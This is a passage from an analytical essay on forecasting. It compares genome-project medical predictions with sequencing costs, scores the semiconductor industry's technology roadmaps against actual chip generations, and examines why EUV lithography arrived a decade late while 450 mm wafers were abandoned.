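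To get from a sequence to a treatment, researchers have to find which genetic differences affect a disease, work out what each one does in the body, find something that corrects it, and prove in patients that the correction is safe and helps. The genome project made the first step much faster. Collins's laboratory and several others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, after years of work that cost an estimated $50 million. He thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could do it in a few days.

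The later steps did not speed up in the same way. The first drug to act on the faulty cystic fibrosis protein reached American patients in 2012 and suited only about 4 percent of them. A drug combination that suits about 90 percent followed in 2019, thirty years after researchers discovered the gene. Cystic fibrosis is a favourable case, because a fault in a single gene causes it.

Common diseases proved much less favourable. Collins and his co-authors reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to be involved in diabetes. Geneticists have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to its most common form, most of them with tiny effects. If ten genes had accounted for most of the inherited risk, a cheap test could have sorted people usefully into high and low risk. With hundreds, each result by itself is almost no help in predicting risk. A gene with a small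 effect on risk can still point to a good drug target, but drug companies have hundreds of candidates and little idea which to try first.

Even a simple genetic cause doesn't guarantee a useful test. Collins's 1999 lecture cites hereditary hemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, one mutation accounts for most cases, and doctors can treat it by regularly drawing blood. But many people with the mutation never become ill, and nobody could predict which ones would, so testing everyone would have labelled many healthy people as patients.

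Gene therapy had a different obstacle, getting a working gene into the right cells safely. A young man died in an American trial in 1999, and in 2002 a child in a French trial developed cancer because of the virus used to carry the gene. Cancer treatment did better than most fields because some cancers depend on one identifiable fault. The leukaemia drug imatinib, which blocks an abnormal protein that appears when two chromosomes fuse, was already producing dramatic results in early trials around 2000.

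GEN's specialists mention doctors who don't know how to act on genetic test results and insurers who won't reliably pay for the tests. Collins had foreseen the need for training and helped set up a coalition to teach genetics to doctors and nurses, but it ran out of money and closed in 2013.

### Why the price held and the medicine slipped

Around 2000, Collins was far too pessimistic about the price of sequencing a genome and too optimistic about medical progress. He explained the slow medical progress by saying that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. That explanation doesn't fit the price of sequencing, because there he underestimated short-term progress.

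A more likely explanation is that the $1,000 target and the medical forecasts depended on different kinds of unknowns. In 2004 engineers could already read DNA and needed to do it faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel. They had many possible ways to do this, and only one had to work. The medical forecasts depended on how many genes contribute to common diseases, which engineering could not change.

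The comparison is not quite fair, because the price target had a budget, a programme director and regular cost reports, while the medical forecasts had no such programme behind them. In its reply to the 1999 lecture, the U.S. Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention warned that there was little investment in the studies that Collins's scenario would need, so some of the delay may come from a lack of funding. But the search for genes was funded. An international project catalogued common human variation in only three years, from 2002 to 2005, and the large studies built on it found a great many variants. Although this work went well, most of the inherited risk was still unexplained.

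### The predictions for 2030

In October 2020 the NHGRI published ten "bold predictions" for 2030, several of which restate earlier hopes with new dates. The institute predicted that genomic testing would become as routine as a blood count, which goes well beyond what Collins had expected of primary care by 2010, and that doctors would be able to tell what any genetic variant means for a patient's health. It also expected cures that alter the genome for dozens of genetic diseases, and that any research laboratory would be able to routinely produce and analyse a complete human genome.

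The sequencing prediction looks the safest. The gap-free sequence of 2022 came out less than two years after the prediction, although it took a large consortium to produce. Cures are the easiest outcome to count. By the end of 2024, American regulators had approved gene therapies for about ten inherited diseases, including one for sickle cell disease that edits the patient's own DNA. At the pace of the early 2020s, the total would reach roughly two dozen by the end of 2030, but it is doubtful that all of them would count as cures.

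The prediction about variants is further from coming true. The institute expects the label "variant of uncertain significance" to be obsolete by 2030, but laboratories still regularly use it. Doctors can also harm patients by misreading the label. Laura Hercher, who directs research in human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN about a study of women with uncertain variants in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. A significant number of them were having both breasts removed, which suggested that their surgeons had overestimated the risk.

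## The semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps since 1992

### Moore's two predictions

Moore's law, which people compare with the price of sequencing, began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five of the company's products and saw that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He extended the line to 1975, from about 64 components to 65,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, about half the number he had forecast and one year behind at his predicted rate.

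Moore expected the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component to double; he was not forecasting the largest chip anyone could build. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of processing the silicon over more of them, but a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number.

In 1975 Gordon Moore slowed his forecast for the number of components on a chip to a doubling every two years. He credited about half of the past growth to smaller components and larger chips, and the rest to designers wasting less space between components. Intel's new memory chips had almost no space left to save, so he expected growth from saving space to end. Intel soon gave up on those chips because they made too many errors, but the number of components on processors has still doubled about every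 two years.

A chip factory depends on printing machines, chemicals and measuring instruments from many suppliers, which all have to be ready for the same generation of chips. A company can't work out what to develop from Moore's doubling time alone, so the roadmaps turned it into thousands of smaller requirements with dates.

### From SEMATECH to the international roadmap

Japanese chipmakers overtook the Americans in market share in the mid-1980s, and the American companies responded by founding SEMATECH. In June 1987, about 20 planners from its future members began a series of workshops on some 30 topics, with the goal of making 0.35-micrometre features by 1993. They listed X-rays as one option for printing the features. SEMATECH demonstrated 0.35-micrometre technology on schedule, by the end of 1993. Spencer and Seidel recall that the industry decided only in 1994 to keep using its existing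 ultraviolet light for that generation, a method the planners had not foreseen.

A presidential advisory committee organized the 1991 workshop that proposed 0.12-micrometre chips by 2000, a plan it called MicroTech 2000. Chipmakers generally thought they could go that fast but doubted that it would be profitable. The committee was about to disband, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, to take over. Moore, by then Intel's chairman, led the association's technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Texas for three days to agree on the first national roadmap.

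New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). From 1999 a full edition appeared every two years. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) names the trade associations of all five regions as joint sponsors. The last edition is dated 2015 and came out in July 2016. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, runs the successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which also covers data centres and quantum computing, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020).

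### How planners made an edition

A coordinating committee first drafted a table of overall targets for the next 15 years, based in the early editions on the assumed fourfold growth every three years. Working groups then each took one technology, such as lithography (printing the patterns), wiring or packaging, and worked out what it would have to achieve to meet the targets. Their members came from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories. The groups and the committee exchanged drafts until the numbers were consistent, and then defended them in an open meeting. Almost 300 people attended the 1994 meeting. The process cost about $1 million a year.

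The roadmaps covered fifteen years, or five generations of chips. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, companies were to pay for work on the nearest two generations themselves. The whole research community would share the cost of the next two, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the search for ideas for the fifth.

Colours in the roadmaps' tables showed how ready the industry was to meet each requirement. A white cell meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, and a yellow cell meant they knew of one. A red cell meant nobody knew how to manufacture what the table required. Engineers called a stretch of red cells the "red brick wall".

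The rows below come from the 2001 edition's table for DRAM, the standard memory chip. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in the chip's pattern.

| Requirement | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-pitch (nanometres) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Area of a memory cell (square micrometres) | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.0122 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
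| Insulator, as equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide (nanometres) | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Time a cell must hold its charge (milliseconds) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The third row set the target for a company that made insulating films. By 2007, its film had to store as much charge as a layer of silicon dioxide about one atom thick, and the fourth row allowed no extra leakage. Silicon dioxide could not meet both requirements, so the company had six years to find a material that could meet them in a thicker film. The 2016 figure is a small fraction of an atom's width, which suggests that the planners were extending a trend without asking whether any material could meet the target.

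The 1992 planners also gave suppliers a target cost for each square centimetre of finished silicon and assigned 35 percent of it to lithography and 25 percent to wiring and etching.

No one was responsible for reaching any particular milestone, and the roadmap had no research money of its own, so it worked by changing other organisations' plans. For example, the 1992 groups concluded that the industry was neglecting design, testing and packaging in favour of factory processes, and SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those areas the following year. The U.S. government used the roadmap to help set priorities for its own chip research.

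### The score for feature sizes

The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps give the same year for each generation, although the 1994 planners changed 0.12 micrometres to 0.13. Kyu lists when processors of each generation came out. The slip ratios count whole years from 1992, except in the last row, where the first date comes from the 1994 roadmap.

| Feature size (micrometres) | MicroTech 2000 date | Roadmap date | First processors | Early by | Slip ratio against the roadmap |
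| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | March 1995 | On time | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | January 1998 | On time | 1.0 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | October 1999 | 2 years | 0.78 |
| 0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | July 2001 | 3 years | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | None | 2007 | May 2004 (as 90 nanometres) | 3 years | 0.80 |
| 0.07 | None | 2010 | January 2006 (as 65 nanometres) | 4 years | 0.75 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 1994 roadmap's dates are for first shipments of memory chips, not processors. But memory chips were early too, since the 2001 edition has them at 130 nanometres in 2001, three years ahead of the 1994 roadmap's date. Every generation was one or two years later than in MicroTech 2000, but that plan was a proposal to speed the industry up, not a forecast.

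Chipmakers had moved from a new generation every three years to one about every two, and the planners re-baselined the roadmap to match, moving its dates earlier rather than later. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) compares the 1999 and 2001 forecasts under the heading of continuing acceleration. A 130-nanometre memory chip that was three years early by the 1994 roadmap was on time by the 2001 edition.

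Chip capacity grew more slowly than planners had expected from the smaller features. The 1992 roadmap projected a 16-gigabit memory chip for 2007, but Samsung started mass-producing one in 2018, a slip ratio of 1.7. One reason is that the planners expected memory chips to grow from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres, while manufacturers mostly used smaller features to make cheaper chips. Kyu notes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years instead of quadrupling every three. Over 15 years, the number therefore grew about 180-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

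### Did the long-range forecasts work?

The memory cell is a good test because each edition has a new forecast of its area. These are the areas that successive editions give for 2013. The last is the planners' figure from 2013 itself, which is the closest thing to an actual result.

| Edition | Cell area for 2013 (square micrometres) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 0.0041 | 13 percent too small |
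| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 | 30 percent too large |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 18 percent too small |
| 2011 | 0.0031 | 33 percent too small |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | – |

The forecast made 12 years ahead was the most accurate, and the one made two years ahead was the least accurate. Some of that is probably luck, but the planners also overreacted to news. They slowed the schedule when progress looked poor, then sped it up too much after a breakthrough in 2007.

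In the 2001 forecast, the cell for 2013 was red, meaning that no solution was known. Engineers found one by 2007, using a radically different transistor structure, and had it ready for production by 2013. According to Kyu, finding such a solution and preparing it for mass production typically took 12 to 15 years, so a warning 12 years ahead was only just early enough.

Red cells were much less useful as predictions that progress would stop. In 2005 almost all the cells for transistors beyond the 45-nanometre generation were red, but processors of the next generation, 32 nanometres, came out in March 2010.

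### When the names stopped meaning anything

Judged by node name, processors continued to arrive ahead of the roadmap. In the 2001 edition, 22 nanometres was projected for 2016, but processors sold as 22-nanometre chips came out in April 2012. By then, however, the name of a technology node no longer matched any dimension on the chip. According to EEJournal's *The Road Ahead*, the 2008 update already contained a complaint that marketing announcements were blurring the definition of a node.

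A transistor's gate is the electrode that switches the current on and off, and a shorter gate generally makes a faster transistor. The roadmap's 2001 edition projected that gate lengths in fast processors would shrink from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 9 in 2016, with low-power chips two years behind. But SemiWiki put the gate length at about 34 nanometres in the phone chips of 2016, which were sold as 16 or 14 nanometres. The roadmap had projected that length for low-power chips around 2006 or 2007.

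Wire spacing stayed roughly on schedule long after gate length had fallen behind. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would reach a half-pitch of 25 nanometres in 2016. Intel's 14-nanometre process, introduced in 2014, had its finest wires 52 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 26. Despite the process's name, neither its half-pitch nor its gate length was close to 14 nanometres.

### Why clock speeds stalled

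The roadmap's worst failure was its forecast of clock speed, the number of steps a processor can take per second. The 2001 edition predicted about 11.5 gigahertz (billions of steps per second) in 2010 and almost 29 in 2016. Intel was already selling 3-gigahertz processors in 2002, and around 2018 Kyu still described typical speeds as often above 3 gigahertz.

The forecast relied on a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974. The heat a chip produces per unit of area depends on four things:

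heat ∝ transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the charge a transistor needs for each volt. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, each has 1/1.4 of the capacitance, the square of the voltage halves, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power changes by a factor of 2 × 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4 = 1, so the chip is faster and no hotter. Dennard's rule also made long-range planning possible, since one shrink factor determined most of the other requirements.

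If the voltage stays the same, the product is 2 and the heat doubles with every generation, which is roughly what chipmakers faced in the early 2000s. To run at a lower voltage, a transistor must also switch on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more when it is off. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015) gives the limit as about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, so lowering the switch-on voltage by 60 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold. Once transistors were leaking badly, engineers could not keep cutting the voltage.

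The planners were slow to accept this. In the 2008 update, they postponed the drop below 1 volt for fast chips by about five years, to 2020. Chipmakers had meanwhile found another use for their extra transistors, putting several processors on one chip.

### The forecast that shrinking would end

ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) already warned that most known chip technologies would be near or at their limits in 10 to 15 years. The last edition forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer make economic sense after 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). It didn't forecast an end to progress, because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them in layers.

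They also expected a change in transistor design. In a finFET, the standard design of the time, the gate wraps around three sides of a thin silicon fin. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the silicon completely, which controls leakage better. The working-group slides *ITRS More Moore* (Badaroglu, 2015) date the finFET to 2011–2019 and the first gate-all-around design to 2018–2024.

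Gate-all-around transistors arrived later than projected. Samsung began producing chips with them in 2022, seven years after the 2015 slides instead of the projected three, a slip ratio of 2.3. Intel's first processors with them reached laptops in January 2026.

The forecast of when transistors would stop shrinking looks roughly right about the date but too optimistic about how small they would get first. Planners expected the distance between neighbouring gates to level off at 24 nanometres, according to a white paper for the successor roadmap quoted by DVHardware. In Intel's 2026 laptop processors, that distance is about 50 nanometres, the same as in the company's 2023 generation. Intel still reports fitting about 30 percent more onto the same area than with its previous process, thanks to the new transistor and to moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

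Stacking has gone faster than the planners expected, at least in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The last edition lists more than 100 layers as a difficult challenge for 2023 to 2030, but manufacturers passed 100 before 2020 and 300 by the end of 2024. Stacking a processor's transistors in the same way is much harder, and the processors on sale in 2026 still have a single layer of them.

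### Why the international roadmap ended

The Semiconductor Industry Association said that people were no longer interested in the roadmap, according to Fudzilla's *Transistors will stop shrinking in five years* (2016). That explanation is thin, but rising factory costs could help explain why interest faded. Kyu estimates that the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Few companies could still afford to build the most advanced ones. A supplier with few potential customers can ask each one what it needs, so a public table is less useful to it.

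The tables also became harder to write once Dennard's rule stopped holding. Until then, everyone had wanted smaller transistors. Afterwards, companies had to choose between speed, power and cost, and the best choice was different for a phone and a data centre.

### Why did the pace hold?

The most popular explanation is that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, argues in IEEE Spectrum that nothing about the pace was inevitable. Companies came to expect it and worked to keep up because they feared falling behind competitors.

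Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes more deliberate management. On this account, Moore used Moore's law to push Intel's engineers, sell its chips and outcompete other firms. Intel relied on other companies for materials and machines, so it couldn't keep the pace alone. Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to control the direction and timing of other companies' work. This helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

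Neither explanation can account for the start of the trend. The density of memory chips was already doubling about every 26 months in the late 1970s, long before the first roadmap. Competition was then enough to keep companies to that pace. When American companies ran into trouble with the 64-kilobit generation around 1980, Japanese companies reached the market almost two years ahead of most of them and took it over. In earlier years, such trouble would have delayed the whole generation.

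The roadmap's record also suggests that its targets were not purely self-fulfilling. Companies arrived three years early around 2000, when they would have arrived on time if they had only been following the published dates, although some may have tried to beat those dates. Clock speed is stronger evidence because it stalled when the physics changed, even though it was in the same tables as feature size and the same companies read them. A published target can get companies to work on the same problem at the same time, but they can meet it only if the problem has a solution.

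An experience curve would explain the pace even if the industry had set no targets. If costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, and total production doubles at regular intervals, then costs fall at a steady rate, just as they would if every company were keeping to a schedule.

Sceptics reply that there was never one steady pace to explain, because people kept redefining Moore's law to fit the data. The stated doubling time has been one year, two years and, in popular versions, 18 months. The quantity said to double has changed from the number of components per chip at which each component costs least to the density of memory chips and even the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. The sceptics' objection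 to calling it a law is fair, but it is weaker against the roadmaps, because the planners published sizes and dates in advance. It still applies to anyone who scores the later generations by name.

Kyu concludes that cause and effect are hard to demonstrate, and nobody seems to have done the studies that could settle the matter. If the roadmap worked as a target, suppliers should have changed their spending soon after planners moved a date, and changed it more for technologies in the tables than for similar ones outside them. If Lécuyer's account is right, company archives should show that Intel's people got particular requirements into the tables and that suppliers started work because of them. Access to the tables was not enough to succeed commercially. Japanese companies had the same information, and their market share fell almost continuously for 30 years.

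To tell whether the roadmap's targets drove progress or chips simply improved with cumulative production, as an experience curve predicts, researchers would need a period when production departed from its usual growth. The best candidate is 2001, when world chip sales fell by about a third. The 90-nanometre generation still arrived in 2004, as the roadmap's 2001 edition had forecast, which slightly favours the targets as the explanation. But sales fell much more than production because prices had collapsed, so a proper test would need to count the transistors made.

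## Two roadmap items that failed: EUV lithography and 450 mm wafers

Chipmakers reached most of their planned feature sizes on time or early, but they missed two large items on their roadmaps. EUV lithography, which prints chips with a new kind of light, came ten years later than Intel had planned, and the larger 450 mm wafer never arrived.

### Why chipmakers wanted a different light

To print one layer of a chip, a machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. A lens then projects a reduced image onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Light spreads out when it passes through small openings, which limits how fine a pattern any lens can project. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Lithography* (2005) gives the limit as:

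smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens focuses and on what fills the gap between lens and wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the resist and on optical techniques, and the planners expected to lower it to about 0.3.

The best machines in 2005 used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA cannot exceed 1. Water raises the limit to 1.44, so the finest possible half-pitch is about 0.3 × 193 / 1.44 = 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The first production EUV machines had an NA of only 0.33, but the same formula gives a half-pitch of 12 nanometres.

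### What made EUV hard

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask has to be a mirror. *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (Halfhill, 2003) describes a blank mask as a stack of about 80 flawless layers. Intel had a prototype that could find every bump 11 nanometres high on a six-inch blank in 20 minutes, which Halfhill compares to finding every two-inch bump in California. Ordinary masks have a transparent cover to keep dust off, but in 2005 nobody knew how to make one for EUV.

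In an EUV light source, a generator releases 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, and a laser hits every droplet twice. This turns the tin into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. The process also sprays tin debris at the mirror that collects the light.

*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) tells the story from inside ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all the world's EUV machines. Its engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German optics firm Zeiss solved that problem fairly quickly. The light source then held up the programme for years.

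The resist made the problem worse because it needed more light than planned. In 2005 the planners wanted one that needed less than 10 millijoules per square centimetre, but IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020) assumes 36 for chips then in production. The higher dose is needed because photons arrive at random. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193-nanometre one, so the same dose contains far fewer of them, and a tiny spot may by chance receive too few to print properly. Contact holes then go missing or neighbouring lines merge. A less sensitive resist averages over more photons but needs a stronger source or a longer exposure. This is probably one reason why the power engineers thought they needed rose from 115 watts in 2005 to 250 watts by 2014.

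### Sixteen years instead of six

In February 2003 Intel planned to start pilot production with EUV in 2007 or 2008 and mass production in 2009. IBM refused to name a date. It had doubts, all later justified, about when EUV machines and flawless mask blanks would be available and whether chipmakers would keep using older kinds of light for longer than expected.

The earliest expectation in the table below and the 2014 forecast by ASML's chief executive come from Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014). Two others come from an industry talk that SemiWiki describes, and the last comes from ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. The first product with EUV-printed chips was a Samsung phone in 2019.

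| Forecast made | Forecaster | First production expected | Years late | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1990s | General expectation | 2005–2006 | 13 to 14 | about 2.8 |
| 2003 | Intel | 2009 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 2005 | Industry talk | 2011 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 2005 | International roadmap | 2013 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2006 | Industry talk | 2013 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | ASML's chief executive | 2016 | 3 | 2.5 |
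| 2017 | Samsung and Intel | By 2019 | 0 (Samsung) | 1.0 |

From the late 1990s to 2006, forecasts kept putting EUV production roughly six to eight years away. The only accurate forecast came after the light source had reached its target power, when most of the uncertainty was gone. Intel had meant to be first, but Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, shipped the first products.

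Pessimists were also wrong about EUV. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, quotes a conference speaker who predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

### From 10 watts to 250

The power of the source limits how fast an EUV machine can print. At 250 watts, a machine could process about 125 wafers an hour. If speed scales with power, a machine with a 12-watt source would process about six, far too few for a factory that has to pay off a machine costing over $100 million.

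In *Advances in EUV light sources*, Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues (2012) at Cymer, a Californian light-source maker, reported that their installed sources produced 20 watts. That October, lithography experts hoped to reach 200 watts by 2014, according to *Moore's Law threatened by lithography woes* (Merritt, 2012). But in April 2014 Nanowerk put the real figure at 10 to 15 watts. The apparent decline may only reflect the difference between a maker's rating and what customers got in daily use, but there was clearly little progress in those two years.

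After that the power rose quickly. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) reports a stable 210 watts, and ASML announced 250 watts in July 2017. Reaching the experts' figure of 200 watts had taken about twice as long as they hoped. An ASML abstract on SemiWiki reports that customers now run 500-watt sources.

By 2014 companies and governments had spent an estimated $15 to $20 billion on EUV. When the U.S. Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to keep the national laboratories working on it. In 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its three biggest customers agreed to buy shares and help pay for its research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer for about $2.5 billion.

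The history of EUV's former rivals suggests that money and time don't always solve problems of this kind. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography, behind three that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Canon invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electrons, but both gave up.

### How chips kept shrinking without it

The 2005 roadmap set dates for half-pitches and listed several possible ways to reach each one, in order of likelihood. It ranked EUV as the most likely way to reach 32 nanometres, but chipmakers got there with methods lower on the list.

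Immersion lithography raises NA by putting water between the lens and the wafer. It was cheap enough and worked soon enough that the industry dropped another roadmap item, a switch to 157-nanometre light that it had expected around 2005.

Multiple patterning gets around the limit on half-pitch by printing one layer in several steps. With two masks, each carries every second line, so the lines on each mask are twice as far apart as in the finished pattern. The machine has to place the second set of lines exactly between the first, and every extra mask adds cost and increases the risk of defects. According to SemiWiki, immersion alone could print lines 80 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 40, and double patterning reduced the spacing to about 50.

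Intel's 32-nanometre processors, the generation for which it had planned EUV, came out in early 2010 without it. Chipmakers then kept using the older light for several more generations, at steeply rising cost. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV. ASML has a reason to stress the difference because it wants to sell EUV machines, though it sells the older kind too. Some manufacturers did make 7-nanometre chips entirely with immersion lithography.

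The success of the substitutes also explains part of the ten-year delay. VerWey notes that it made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s, and Halfhill had warned in 2003 that manufacturers would put off buying expensive new machines if they could keep using the older light. Waiting was sensible for these customers while they had that option, but it can't explain the delay after 2012, when the same customers were paying ASML to speed up and the EUV light source was still too weak.

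### The plan for larger wafers

A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. If a machine can process as many large wafers per hour as small ones, it produces more than twice as many chips, and each chip costs less. The industry introduced 200-millimetre wafers in 1991 and 300-millimetre wafers in 2001. The 2005 roadmap showed 450-millimetre wafers in production from 2012.

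In May 2008 the three largest chipmakers adopted the same year as their target for a pilot line. Their announcement, *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), justified the date mainly by the ten-year interval between earlier changes in wafer size, which is little evidence of whether anyone would build the machines.

In 2006, the equipment analyst G. Dan Hutcheson had already called the 2012 target for 450 mm wafers virtually impossible, according to Solid State Technology's *ISS 2007 REPORT* (2007). He expected the change between 2020 and 2025, partly because a new lithography machine alone could take ten years to develop. He also thought equipment suppliers would refuse to pay, because they had borne most of the cost of the move to 300 mm and had seen little return.

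### Who would pay, and for what?

Supporters of the larger wafer promised to cut costs by 30 percent. Ellis (2010), a vice president of SEMI, the equipment suppliers' trade association, disputed this. Some machines process a whole wafer at once and benefit from a larger one. Others, including lithography machines, process the wafer bit by bit, so a larger one takes longer. SEMI calculated that the output of these machines would rise only 1.24-fold on average, while supporters assumed 2.31-fold, which included some extra chips gained at the wafer's edge. The difference mattered because lithography made up 30 to 40 percent of manufacturing costs. SEMI estimated the saving at about 8 percent.

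The development cost was about $25 billion. Ellis expected suppliers to have revenue of $20.7 billion in 2010 and to be able to spend 15 percent of it, or $3.1 billion, on research. At that rate, developing the larger wafer would have taken their entire research budget for eight years, while they also had to develop EUV and multiple patterning.

Intel's Bob Bruck put the cost at only $6 to $8 billion, according to Solid State Technology's *450mm topic sizzles at SEMI's ITPC event*. Each side stood to benefit from its own figure. But IC Knowledge, a research firm much more optimistic than SEMI about the savings, also estimated $25 billion or more, which makes the higher figure more believable. Even by Bruck's estimate, suppliers would have spent 30 to 45 percent of their net cash flow for four years and earned nothing from it until at least 2015.

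Chipmakers also need fewer machines when each one is more productive. They answered that cheaper chips would increase demand and make up for the lost machine sales. George's (2009) MIT master's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, compares the suppliers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppliers might all be better off if none built the new machines, but one that held back while its rivals went ahead could lose its customers. George nevertheless concluded that the change to larger wafers would be good for the equipment industry because many firms would leave the market and the survivors would make better profits, but that argument was unlikely to persuade a supplier that might have to leave.

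### How the plan ended

Technical work on 450 mm wafers was progressing by 2013. Five chipmakers had formed a consortium in New York State, and G450C (2013), a briefing by the consortium, reported that more than 25 machines were due for delivery that year. By then the chipmakers wanted pilot lines in 2016 and volume production in 2018.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research describes how he turned the company against 450 mm wafers. TSMC had liked larger wafers when its competitors were smaller firms that couldn't afford them, but by 2013 its main competitors were Intel and Samsung, both bigger than TSMC. Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000 research engineers to TSMC's 6,000, and that the new wafer would need 3,000 at each company. That would leave TSMC with 3,000 engineers for everything else, while Intel would have 5,000.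 All the equipment makers he consulted opposed the change.

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, decided to withdraw after holding at least ten meetings on the question. To avoid appearing backward, the company would say its priority was advanced technology. Chiang delivered this message to Intel and Samsung at a private meeting in San Francisco in July 2013. He recalls that Intel's representative walked out angry, and that Intel announced the same priority the next day.

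This is one participant's recollection nine years later, and it makes the plan's end sound more sudden than it was. According to SemiWiki, others date the end to 2014, when Intel pulled back because its factories were underused. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium closed at the end of 2016 and that its members declined to start a second phase.

In *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, Van Gerven concludes from Chiang's account that competition rather than cost ended the project. The two are hard to separate, because Chiang objected that committing the same number of engineers would hurt TSMC more than Intel. His case would have been weaker if suppliers had been willing to do most of the work, as they had for 300 millimetres.

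By the end of 2026 the wait was at least three times the seven years that the 2005 roadmap allowed.

### Why EUV survived and the larger wafer did not

An EUV machine can work in an existing factory. Chipmakers use it for the few layers with the finest patterns and print the rest with older machines, so a customer benefits from the first EUV machine it buys. A factory for 450-millimetre wafers needs every type of machine in the new size before it can make any chips. Those machines come from many suppliers, and each had good reason to wait until the others had committed.

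The two projects also differed in who stood to benefit. ASML could expect to recover its spending on EUV, especially after Nikon, its last competitor, gave up in 2011. Suppliers had quoted $15 to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, and by 2010 the price was $120 million. With 450 mm wafers, suppliers would have paid for most of the development while the biggest chipmakers collected most of the savings.

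The chipmakers could have fixed this by paying the suppliers. Chiang estimates that Intel spent a couple of billion dollars on preparations, but Semiconductor Engineering reported that Intel said at an industry event that it could not do it alone. Samsung and TSMC would not share the cost on terms that suppliers would accept.

EUV had coordination problems too. The U.S. government would not let the American consortium license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, and the consortium's former head later wrote that this had prevented strong competition among suppliers. But EUV needed only one successful machine maker, and chipmakers were running out of cheap alternatives to it. They did have an alternative to 450-millimetre wafers, since they could keep using 300-millimetre ones.

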